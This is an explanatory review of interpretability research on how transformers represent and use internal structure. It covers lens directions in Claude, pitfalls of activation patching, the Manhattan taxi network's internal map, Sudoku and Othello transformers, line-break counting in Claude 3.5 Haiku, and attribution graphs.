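Multiplying by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "Spanish" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "Spanish" now or later. These directions are therefore computed from effects on the output, unlike a probe's direction, which is learned from labels.

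The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it to do different tasks with the text. For each task, they swapped the amounts of "Spanish" and "French" in the activations and left the rest unchanged.

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
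| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Still correct |

The lens could read "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, and the results were similar across eight passages. Continuing the passage requires information about its language, so Claude must have used some other representation of the language.

The researchers compare these directions to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a small shared store of information that many processes can read. They split vectors for various concepts into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When Claude had to name something it had silently chosen, replacing the lens part with that of another item put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder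 was replaced.

Some of this difference follows from how the researchers defined the directions. In one test, Claude silently chose a sport, and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction changed the sport it named. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that these directions therefore can't just record a decision made elsewhere. But pushing towards "Rugby" makes that word more likely by design, so the swap might change the answer even if the direction normally played no part in the choice.

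The reasoning experiments are more convincing. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time. They also took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers, so the "ant" direction probably doesn't work just by containing some of the direction for "6".

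In a related test with 90 questions, swapping the remainder still changed the answer as expected in 28% of cases, compared with 61% for the lens part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their normal values. Most of the readable variation therefore had little influence on these answers except through a small set of directions.

The lens has directions only for concepts that a single token can name, and some of its readings make no sense. The researchers also can't reliably predict which tasks will depend on these directions. They suggest that this dependence could define whether a task is automatic for the model, but that wouldn't explain why the model uses the directions in one task and not another.

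### Edits that create their own effect

These experiments depend on edits, and an edit can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher patches an activation along only one direction v, where v has length 1:

patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) × v

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later component reads it. The output equals the second, which is 0 for both prompts. Let h_A = (2, 0) and h_B = (0, 0). Copying the whole activation from A to B leaves the output at 0. But copying only its component along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes B's activation to (1, 1) and the output to 1. This edit activates a dormant route that neither prompt uses, but it makes v appear to carry the property that distinguishes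 A from B.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model whose task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. The direction was in an MLP layer that earlier circuit analysis had found almost irrelevant to the task. They expect similar directions to be common in MLPs, because an MLP's output matrix maps many directions in its hidden layer to zero. On the same task, they also found a direction in the residual stream whose role in the known circuit they could verify, so patching along one direction can work.

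They found these directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why this training can exaggerate an effect. Let Δ be the difference between two activations, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. To a first approximation, the effects of patching are

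whole activation: w·Δ

one direction d of length 1: (w·d) × (d·Δ)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. In the two-number example, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of +1 and (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, so they cancel. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. If training rewards larger effects, it will favour such directions.

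Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B to control the model's judgement of film reviews. Patching along it changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire review. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to maximise the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. They recommend comparing any trained edit with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training.

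Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation of the dormant route in 2024, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe an alternative, in which the layer contains two active parts whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes only one. The two-number example fits both descriptions, so the patch's output can't show which is correct. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many layers would contain parts that cancel exactly.

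The edits to Othello-GPT's board are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers fitted the directions used in the edits to the board rather than to the moves they wanted. The Jacobian lens is more vulnerable because it selects directions for their effect on the output, although it averages over many unrelated prompts.

Edits can also miss a real effect, because later components may compensate for the change, as Makelov and colleagues note.

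## Why can a network with an accurate internal map still make wrong moves?

Researchers can also look for an internal map without examining the network's activations, by checking whether its outputs are consistent with one another. Two teams looked for a map in the same transformer, which had learned to give directions in Manhattan. One team tested its outputs and concluded that it had not learned the street map. The other examined its activations, found an accurate map, and traced most of the mistakes to the network losing track of the taxi's position.

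### Legal turns and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi trips into sequences of tokens. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and a token for stopping. The network never receives a map or the names of the intersections along the way. The real street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and at most one street leaves each intersection in each of eight directions.

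Some networks learned from shortest routes between two points, and others from random walks between them. The random-walk network had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and it learned from 91 million routes. On new trips, its top move was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations with 99% accuracy.

Legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that can each hold up to 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible much later, so a good test has to compare longer sequences of moves.

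One test, called compression, compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after either route. The random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1. It did much better at telling apart routes that end in different places, with scores of 0.99 and 1.00.

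They then drew the map implied by the network's directions for 6,400 trips. They kept every intersection in its true position, and their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. The map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that passed over other streets. As a control, they changed random moves in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

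The network also often produced invalid routes after detours. When the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. For a network trained on shortest routes, replacing only 10% of moves this way reduced the share to 6%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

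The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did better. It scored well on both kinds of test and played almost perfectly legal games despite detours, which fits the evidence from editing its internal board. A version trained on championship games failed as soon as the detours began.

### The map in the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network from the inside. For each of 4,516 intersections, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the overall average:

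u(intersection) = average activation at that intersection − overall average

Each intersection's feature was the average activation for that intersection. At layer 18, matching an activation to the nearest average gave the taxi's correct position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections tested.

The original probe had already shown that the position was decodable, so the edits are more important. Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at X, they edited the activation at layer 11:

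h′ = h + 1.5 × u(T) − 1.5 × u(X)

After the edit, the network chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and none without the edit. Directions from linear probes worked at most 59% of the time, although the probes could read the position almost as well. The averages were also computed from where the taxi was, rather than trained to produce the desired move, which avoids one way an edit can create its own effect.

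A street map must also record which intersections are connected. To test whether the network's map does, the researchers inserted one intersection's feature into a prompt whose other activations were averages over many rides. They then gave the network a move and measured which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

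In a second test, linear probes predicted where each legal move would lead with 89.2% accuracy, from starting intersections left out of their training data. The probes may have worked out some of these answers themselves, because the features also encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly. A probe for "north" could learn to pick a feature slightly further north. The insertion test is less open to this objection, but its prompts are artificial. In a smaller network, the insertion score fell during later training while the probes' accuracy kept rising. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a high insertion score as good evidence that a network encodes streets, but they don't treat a low score as evidence that it doesn't.

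### From past positions to the next move

The network locates the taxi using its record of where the taxi has recently been. At each move, the activations hold a feature for the intersection the taxi has reached. Later positions in the sequence can read these features through attention and combine them with the latest move. Beckmann and colleagues tested this on rides of 27 to 34 moves by removing these features from earlier moves and checking whether they could still decode the current intersection.

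| Past positions left in place | Current intersection decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Last 20 | 99.2% |
| Last 6 | 91.7% |
| Most recent only | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect, and removing the record of past moves lowered accuracy only to 99.0%. So the network mostly updates an estimate of its position instead of retracing the whole route.

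The position can be read at layer 18 even after 60 or more moves. Like Othello-GPT, the network has too few layers to finish each position before starting on the next, so it must use several partly finished estimates or build the positions in some other way. The experiments do not show which attention heads are involved or how they combine a position with a move.

Each intersection's feature raises the scores of the moves that are legal there and lowers the scores of the others. At layer 32, applying the output matrix to these features gives logits of about +12 for legal moves and −4 for illegal ones. A similar calculation one layer earlier recovers the complete set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

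Most intersections offer several legal moves, and the network uses a separate representation, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass, to choose between them. To find it, they sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing θ from the taxi to its destination. They took the average activation μ of each group, after removing differences due to the intersection itself, and combined the averages into two directions:

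v_cos = Σ cos(θ) × μ

v_sin = Σ sin(θ) × μ

The amounts of these two directions in an activation give an angle, just as a point's two coordinates do on a graph. The median difference between this angle and the true bearing was 18°. When the researchers set the angle to a bearing they chose, the taxi travelled that way, also with a median error of 18°.

They also removed the compass and let the network complete its rides. At least 99.5% of its moves were still legal, but it often failed to reach its destination.

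| Distance to destination | Arrives normally | Arrives without the compass |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% |

Removing two random directions instead had almost no effect. The network therefore uses largely separate mechanisms to stay on the streets and to head for its destination.

### How the network loses its place

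The trips behind the impossible map were much longer than the network's usual ones, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network had also learned from random walks, so it tended to take indirect routes, which in one sample were 3.7 times as long as the shortest ones. As a result, it was sometimes still far from its destination late in a trip. States at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of the long trips but only 0.1% of ordinary ones, and 57% of the illegal moves happened in these states.

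In these states, the signal for the taxi's true position is unusually weak. This makes errors more likely because the 4,516 intersection features are in superposition. 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so they overlap. On average, a feature is 48° from its nearest neighbour, whereas fully separate features would be 90° apart.

A little geometry shows how this produces mistakes. Let w be the strength of the activation along the true intersection's direction, and let e be the rest of the activation, at right angles to that direction. If a wrong intersection's direction u has cosine similarity c with the true one, its score is w × c + e·u. It beats the true intersection's score of w when

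e·u > w × (1 − c)

For a typical nearest neighbour, c is about 0.67, so the noise e has to contribute only about a third as much as the true signal. A weaker signal lowers this threshold. More noise makes it easier to cross, and the noise grows as a ride gets longer.

Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that these conditions are enough to cause errors. Weakening the signal and adding noise made the network choose illegal moves in states where its top move had been legal. In 400 other such states, they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection. With the strongest push, the top move became illegal in 48% of cases, and every one of these illegal moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection.

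Less is known about why the signal weakens. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, while keeping the route the same, weakened the signal in 87% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network learned this adjustment, but they don't know what it is for.

Researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the network's activations just before each move. They then removed the noise from the position features, kept the true position's signal, and measured how much this lowered the probability the network gave to illegal moves.

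| State before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong feature that overlaps with the true one is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true feature is strongest, but weaker wrong ones are also active | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong feature with little or no overlap is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal for giving up and stopping is also active | 16% | 74% |

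These categories cover nearly all the illegal moves, partly because of how the researchers defined them. For example, a case belongs in the second row if the illegal move is legal at any of the 13 or so wrong intersections with the strongest features. A random intersection passes this check 32% of the time, so a random set of 13 would almost always contain one that passes. The repairs are better evidence than the categories. Strengthening the true signal also helped, removing 75% of the illegal probability in the third row.

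All the repairs rely on the taxi's true position, which the researchers know and the network has partly lost, so the network cannot use them to correct itself. Once a repair makes the position clear, later layers usually choose legal moves. The fault therefore lies mainly in how the network finds the position.

The repairs are also incomplete. In a further test, the researchers added the correct position feature after every move. The share of long trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Either this edit doesn't fully restore the position, or the network has other problems.

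### Why most slips do no harm

Even on long trips, the feature for a wrong intersection was strongest at only about 1.5% of steps, and most of these errors did not lead to an illegal move. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They grouped intersections that had identical sets of legal moves, which gave 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the feature was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Each average included the feature being compared, which inflates the figure for small groups, but the nearest single feature also belonged to the same group 61% of the time.

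Noise is most likely to activate a feature close to the true one, and the taxi can usually make the same moves at the intersections the two features represent. In a typical harmless slip, both intersections had the same legal moves. The network can then use its older record of positions to recover. It corrected about two-thirds of slips within five moves.

This arrangement may be a by-product of how the network learns. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller version through training. After 1,500 updates, it got the complete set of legal moves right for 87% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably decode only 9% of the individual intersections. The network apparently learned which moves were possible before it learned to tell similar intersections apart, and the early grouping largely remained.

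### Did the network learn the map?

Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its outputs. It has recovered the map if it produces a route exactly when the streets allow it. The random-walk network fails by that definition, and the reply doesn't change that. But the strange map drawn from its outputs can't show what the network contains. The control with random errors ruled out isolated mistakes at the same rate, but it did not rule out that the network loses track of its location and then makes moves that would be valid somewhere else.

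The compression test is also less informative than it seemed. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activations correctly represented that intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came later, as the network followed difficult continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

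For the networks trained on shortest routes, evidence from their internals supports the original conclusion. The same methods reliably decoded only 13% to 17% of their intersections, and probes found the next intersection for at most 24% of moves. Yet on ordinary trips, one of these networks found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe read its position with about 92% accuracy in one comparison, but edits along the probe's directions worked only 21% of the time. Neither good navigation nor a high probe score was strong evidence that the network used an accurate map.

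More training also helps. Vafa and colleagues trained their network on one pass through the random walks. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained much narrower networks on six passes through the same data. With random detours on 75% of moves, an ordinary narrow network produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% for Vafa's network. Another narrow network, which also learned to predict its own next activation, reached 95%, and the map drawn from its outputs had fewer errors, most of them local. When Beckmann and colleagues tested these two networks on the harsher detours, their success rates were nearly equal, at 78% and 79%. Both lost track of their location less often than Vafa's network, although their maps were not clearly better.

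Whether the large network's map counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network uses a world model if it first computes a simplified state of the world from the input, then computes the output from that state. They also require checks that the state isn't a trivial consequence of the data or task. The taxi network fits the two-step description well on ordinary trips. On unfamiliar ones, the first step sometimes fails, while the second mostly still works.

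The network is only partly like a lost driver with a correct paper map, because no one has found a separate list of streets in it. Its knowledge of where a street leads appears in how it updates its position, and this updating is the part that fails, for example on a long detour. It seems fair to call its record of intersections and their legal moves a map. The evidence that it also represents the connections between intersections is good but less complete.

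### Can the network apply the structure to something new?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks carry the structure of their world over to new tasks. They took a trained network, trained it a little further on a small new dataset, and examined how it generalised. For Othello, they assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

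The Othello transformer scored 0.703 at giving the same board the same answer, almost identical to the 0.708 of a transformer that had never learned the game. It was also worse at giving different boards different answers. One explanation is that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained Mamba, a network with a different design, to output the full board, it often produced a board with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves.

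The taxi network groups intersections in much the same way, yet it also distinguishes nearly all of them. So a network that groups by legal moves may still have the finer information. The grouping may arise because brief further training makes more use of the coarse information.

In Vafa and colleagues' best-known example, a transformer learned to predict planets' orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), doesn't depend on distance.

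*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the input. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting embeddings, so it had to learn which values were close together. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network without accurate positions can't calculate distances or forces well.

New transformers were trained on continuous coordinates, with some noise to stop errors from building up. The information probes could read from them depended on how many past positions the networks received.

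| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two recent positions give the planet's location and approximate velocity, so the network needs something like the force to work out how the velocity will change. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. The network given 100 positions also made more accurate predictions. A failure to find Newton's law may therefore mean that a network has learned another description that suits its task better. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, in a simplified setting. They did not test whether the networks use the force, and they did not repeat the further training that had produced the strange formulas.

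The choice of new task also matters. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, without giving it any coordinates. A world map was visible in its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the network further on one kind of question at a time. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities to some extent in all seven kinds. After training on distances, it could use them only for distances, although it had started from the same map.

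## How far has any computation been traced from representation to output?

Researchers can explain how the taxi network's position features affect its next move, but not how its attention heads update the position after each turn. Their accounts of Othello-GPT's circuits have even more gaps. Two studies have traced a computation further, one in a small network that solves Sudoku and the other in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has also developed a more general method, which gives less complete explanations but works on many kinds of prompt.

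### A network that solves Sudoku

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid, divided into nine three-by-three boxes, with some digits filled in. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each puzzle was a list of placements, such as "row 3, column 5 is 9", with the given digits first, then the steps of a solving program. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

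Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above 80% accuracy, but probes for facts such as "row 3 already has a 7" were perfect in the middle layers, for every digit and all 27 rows, columns and boxes. Whether a digit can go in an empty cell depends on these facts, because the digit must be missing from the cell's row, column and box. But they don't determine which digit a cell holds, since its row, column and box may each have a 7 while the cell itself is empty.

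Probes for which digits could go in each cell were also perfect, and their directions suggest how the network stores this information. Suppose the direction for "7 is possible here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, one each for the cell's row (r), column (c) and box (b). For two cells that share only a row, the cosine similarity would be

(r + c + b) · (r + c′ + b′) / 3 = 1/3

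and for two cells that share a row and a box it would be 2/3. The averages that Kniazev and Fijalkow measured at the sixth layer were about 0.33 and 0.65, so the network seems to build its information about cells out of facts about rows, columns and boxes.

To test whether the network uses these facts, they took its top predicted placement on each of 300 boards and edited the activations to indicate that the digit was already in that cell's row, column and box. The top prediction changed in about 99% of cases, and at the most sensitive layer the original placement's logit fell by about 25.

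The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because edits in the first three layers also changed the top prediction in 95% to 99% of cases, even though the representation doesn't take its stable form until the fourth. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no comparison with random directions, and they acknowledge that their causal evidence for the representation relies on one kind of edit. In the middle layers, about a quarter of the new top predictions were not valid placements on the original board, so the edit sometimes affected more than its target.

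### Choosing a digit and a cell

A four-by-four puzzle, with the digits 1 to 4 and two-by-two boxes, is enough to show how the network uses these facts to place a digit.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | | | |
| Row 2 | | ? | 3 | |
| Row 3 | | 2 | | |
| Row 4 | | | | |

The cell with the question mark has a 3 in its row, a 2 in its column and a 1 in its box, so it must be 4. Sudoku players call a cell with only one possible digit a naked single.

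In the nine-by-nine network, attention heads in the middle layers rule digits out. Many of them take information mainly from one box, or from a band of three rows or three columns. If a column has a 3, a head that covers the column lowers the logit for a 3 in each of that column's cells. If the 3 is missing, the head raises those logits. In the small grid, heads like these would lower the logits for 1, 2 and 3 in the marked cell and leave 4 with the highest logit.

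Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated three heads by fixing their outputs at the average, and measured the logits of placements that repeat a digit.

| Region the head covers | Change in that region | Change in a region it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head therefore applies the rules in its own region. The effects are small compared with the 25 points from the edit, so other components probably perform much of the same computation.

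Before the last MLP, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.8% of about a million naked singles. The network still has to choose which cell to fill next. In the last MLP, 91 neurons each correspond to one cell and activate when only one digit is possible there. Every cell has at least one such neuron, and ten cells have two. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, so the correct digit still ranks first in its cell and its logit now also exceeds those for placements in other cells.

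To test this, the researchers took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and ablated the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the logit for the other naked single rose slightly. In Othello-GPT, ablating pattern neurons lowered a move's probability by only 1.5 points on average.

This account covers only naked singles, one of the solving program's three techniques, although the paper's abstract calls it an "end-to-end algorithmic account". When no naked singles remained, the program looked for hidden singles. The small grid has one in row 1, column 2. That cell could hold a 3 or a 4, but row 2 already has a 3, so no other cell in the top-left box can hold a 3. The network has to compare several cells to find this, but the 91 neurons respond only when a single cell has one candidate left.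 When both techniques failed, the program guessed a digit and undid the guess if it led to a contradiction. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not trace how the network finds hidden singles, makes guesses or returns to an earlier board.

The account of naked singles has gaps too. It doesn't explain how the heads select the placements they read, or which inputs a neuron uses to detect that its cell has only one candidate.

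### How a language model decides to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models predict line breaks in text with a maximum line width, which is common in emails, source code and scanned articles. A model has to predict a break when the next word won't fit, but the tokens it receives don't indicate how many characters they contain.

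In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the width is 50 characters and the current line, which ends in "also called", has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would take the line to 46 characters, so it fits. "Aluminum" would take it to 51, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break. If i is the number of characters so far, k is the width and j is the length of the next word with its space, the rule is

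break the line if j > k − i

The model starts counting the characters in a line in its first layer. Several attention heads each roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five of these heads together give the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers raise the R² to 0.97.

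Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. Ten features mark overlapping stretches of the curve. One, for example, is active between about 35 and 55 characters. A linear probe can read the count after the early layers with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store it along a single direction.

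The curve makes it easier for the model to compare the count with the width. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their activations together. If both numbers lay along straight lines, the score would grow with i × k and would have no peak where the two are close. But suppose each number n sits on a circle at the angle a × n. The head can rotate one of the circles by a fixed amount, and its score is then

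score = cos(a × (k − i − r))

If the counts fit within one turn, this value is highest when exactly r characters remain. The real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights line up each count with a slightly larger width in this way. Near the end of a line, these heads take information from the previous line break, and this signals that space is running out.

One head isn't enough to separate all the distances that matter, because the output of the first such head is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads in the same layer have different values of r, and their combined output does separate them.

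Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues applied a three-dimensional version of this boundary to real text and got an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one. Some errors come from the simplified boundary, and others from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

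### Testing the line-break account

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the six dimensions that hold the character count, which seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". As in the taxi study, they calculated the averages without reference to the output they wanted.

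A further test changed only the text. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also respond to the symbols "@@", which appear in files that list changes to code. In such files, a line's character count may need to start after the symbols. If the account was right, adding "@@" to ordinary prose should make the model miscount. Adding the symbols did make it miscount, and disrupted its prediction of a line break before "aluminum".

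They then inserted 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs with a large effect came mostly from code, and pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the line break tended to have a larger effect. The researchers call these cases visual illusions. They are strong evidence for the account because they follow from the mechanism and occur without artificial activations.

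The study doesn't show how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it represents uncertainty about the count, or how it handles words made of several tokens. It explains in much less detail how the model predicts "aluminum" in the first place. The study derives the geometry from many texts, with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, but the edits that substitute one count for another all use the aluminum prompt.

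The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made no progress. They did not yet know that the model keeps the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned this from features that a method related to the sparse autoencoder had found without labels.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech looked for the same representation in models with public weights. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and the layer where a linear probe best read the position in the line.

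| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² for position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |

The largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so the training data probably matter more than size. In the better models, the average activations again formed a smooth curve.

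T-Tech describes its evidence as correlational and did not look for the heads that compare the character count with the line width. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the number of characters so far and the number remaining always added up to 150, and probing couldn't distinguish the two. The evidence supports the claim that other models represent position in a line, but doesn't show that they use Claude's method for breaking lines.

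### Replacing a model with readable parts

The geometric analysis of line breaks took researchers a lot of time and required them to know which quantities to measure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less advance knowledge. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an output and how they affected one another.

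Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model. Because a single neuron often plays several unrelated roles, they replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token.

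The replacement only roughly matches the original. For a small 18-layer model, the two gave the same next token on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right but with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, so each head takes information from the same positions in the same proportions as in the original run. They freeze the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly because the researchers built it to match, and the two models may still work differently inside.

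With these parts frozen, the input to any feature t is a plain sum over earlier features s:

input to t = Σ (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Each term is one arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and researchers group the ones with similar roles by hand.

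### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the answer.

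Lindsey and colleagues then edited the original model to test the graph.

| Edit | Effect on other features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, but those for naming a capital hardly change | Another state's capital |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | | Something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with those for California | | "Sacramento" |

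The last edit is the most informative because it produced a specific new answer that the graph predicts. It shows that the model uses a representation of the state, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. The graph shows that one group of features activates another, but not how the model's weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ends in 5. Another group estimated that the sum was around 92. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed the two routes correctly, but it could not reliably predict the exact answer after an edit.

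More systematic tests gave similar results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's predictions of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same edits in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged rapidly over the following layers. In the individual case studies, the researchers usually edited whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group matters and in which direction, but they are weak evidence for the strength of each arrow in the graph.

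### Insight on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement about one model, using the transcoders they had in early 2025. The published examples come from the successful cases, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason tracing fails. In one test, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

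Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later reviewed attribution graphs with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. By then, several groups had built their own versions. A graph of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, again with a shortcut.

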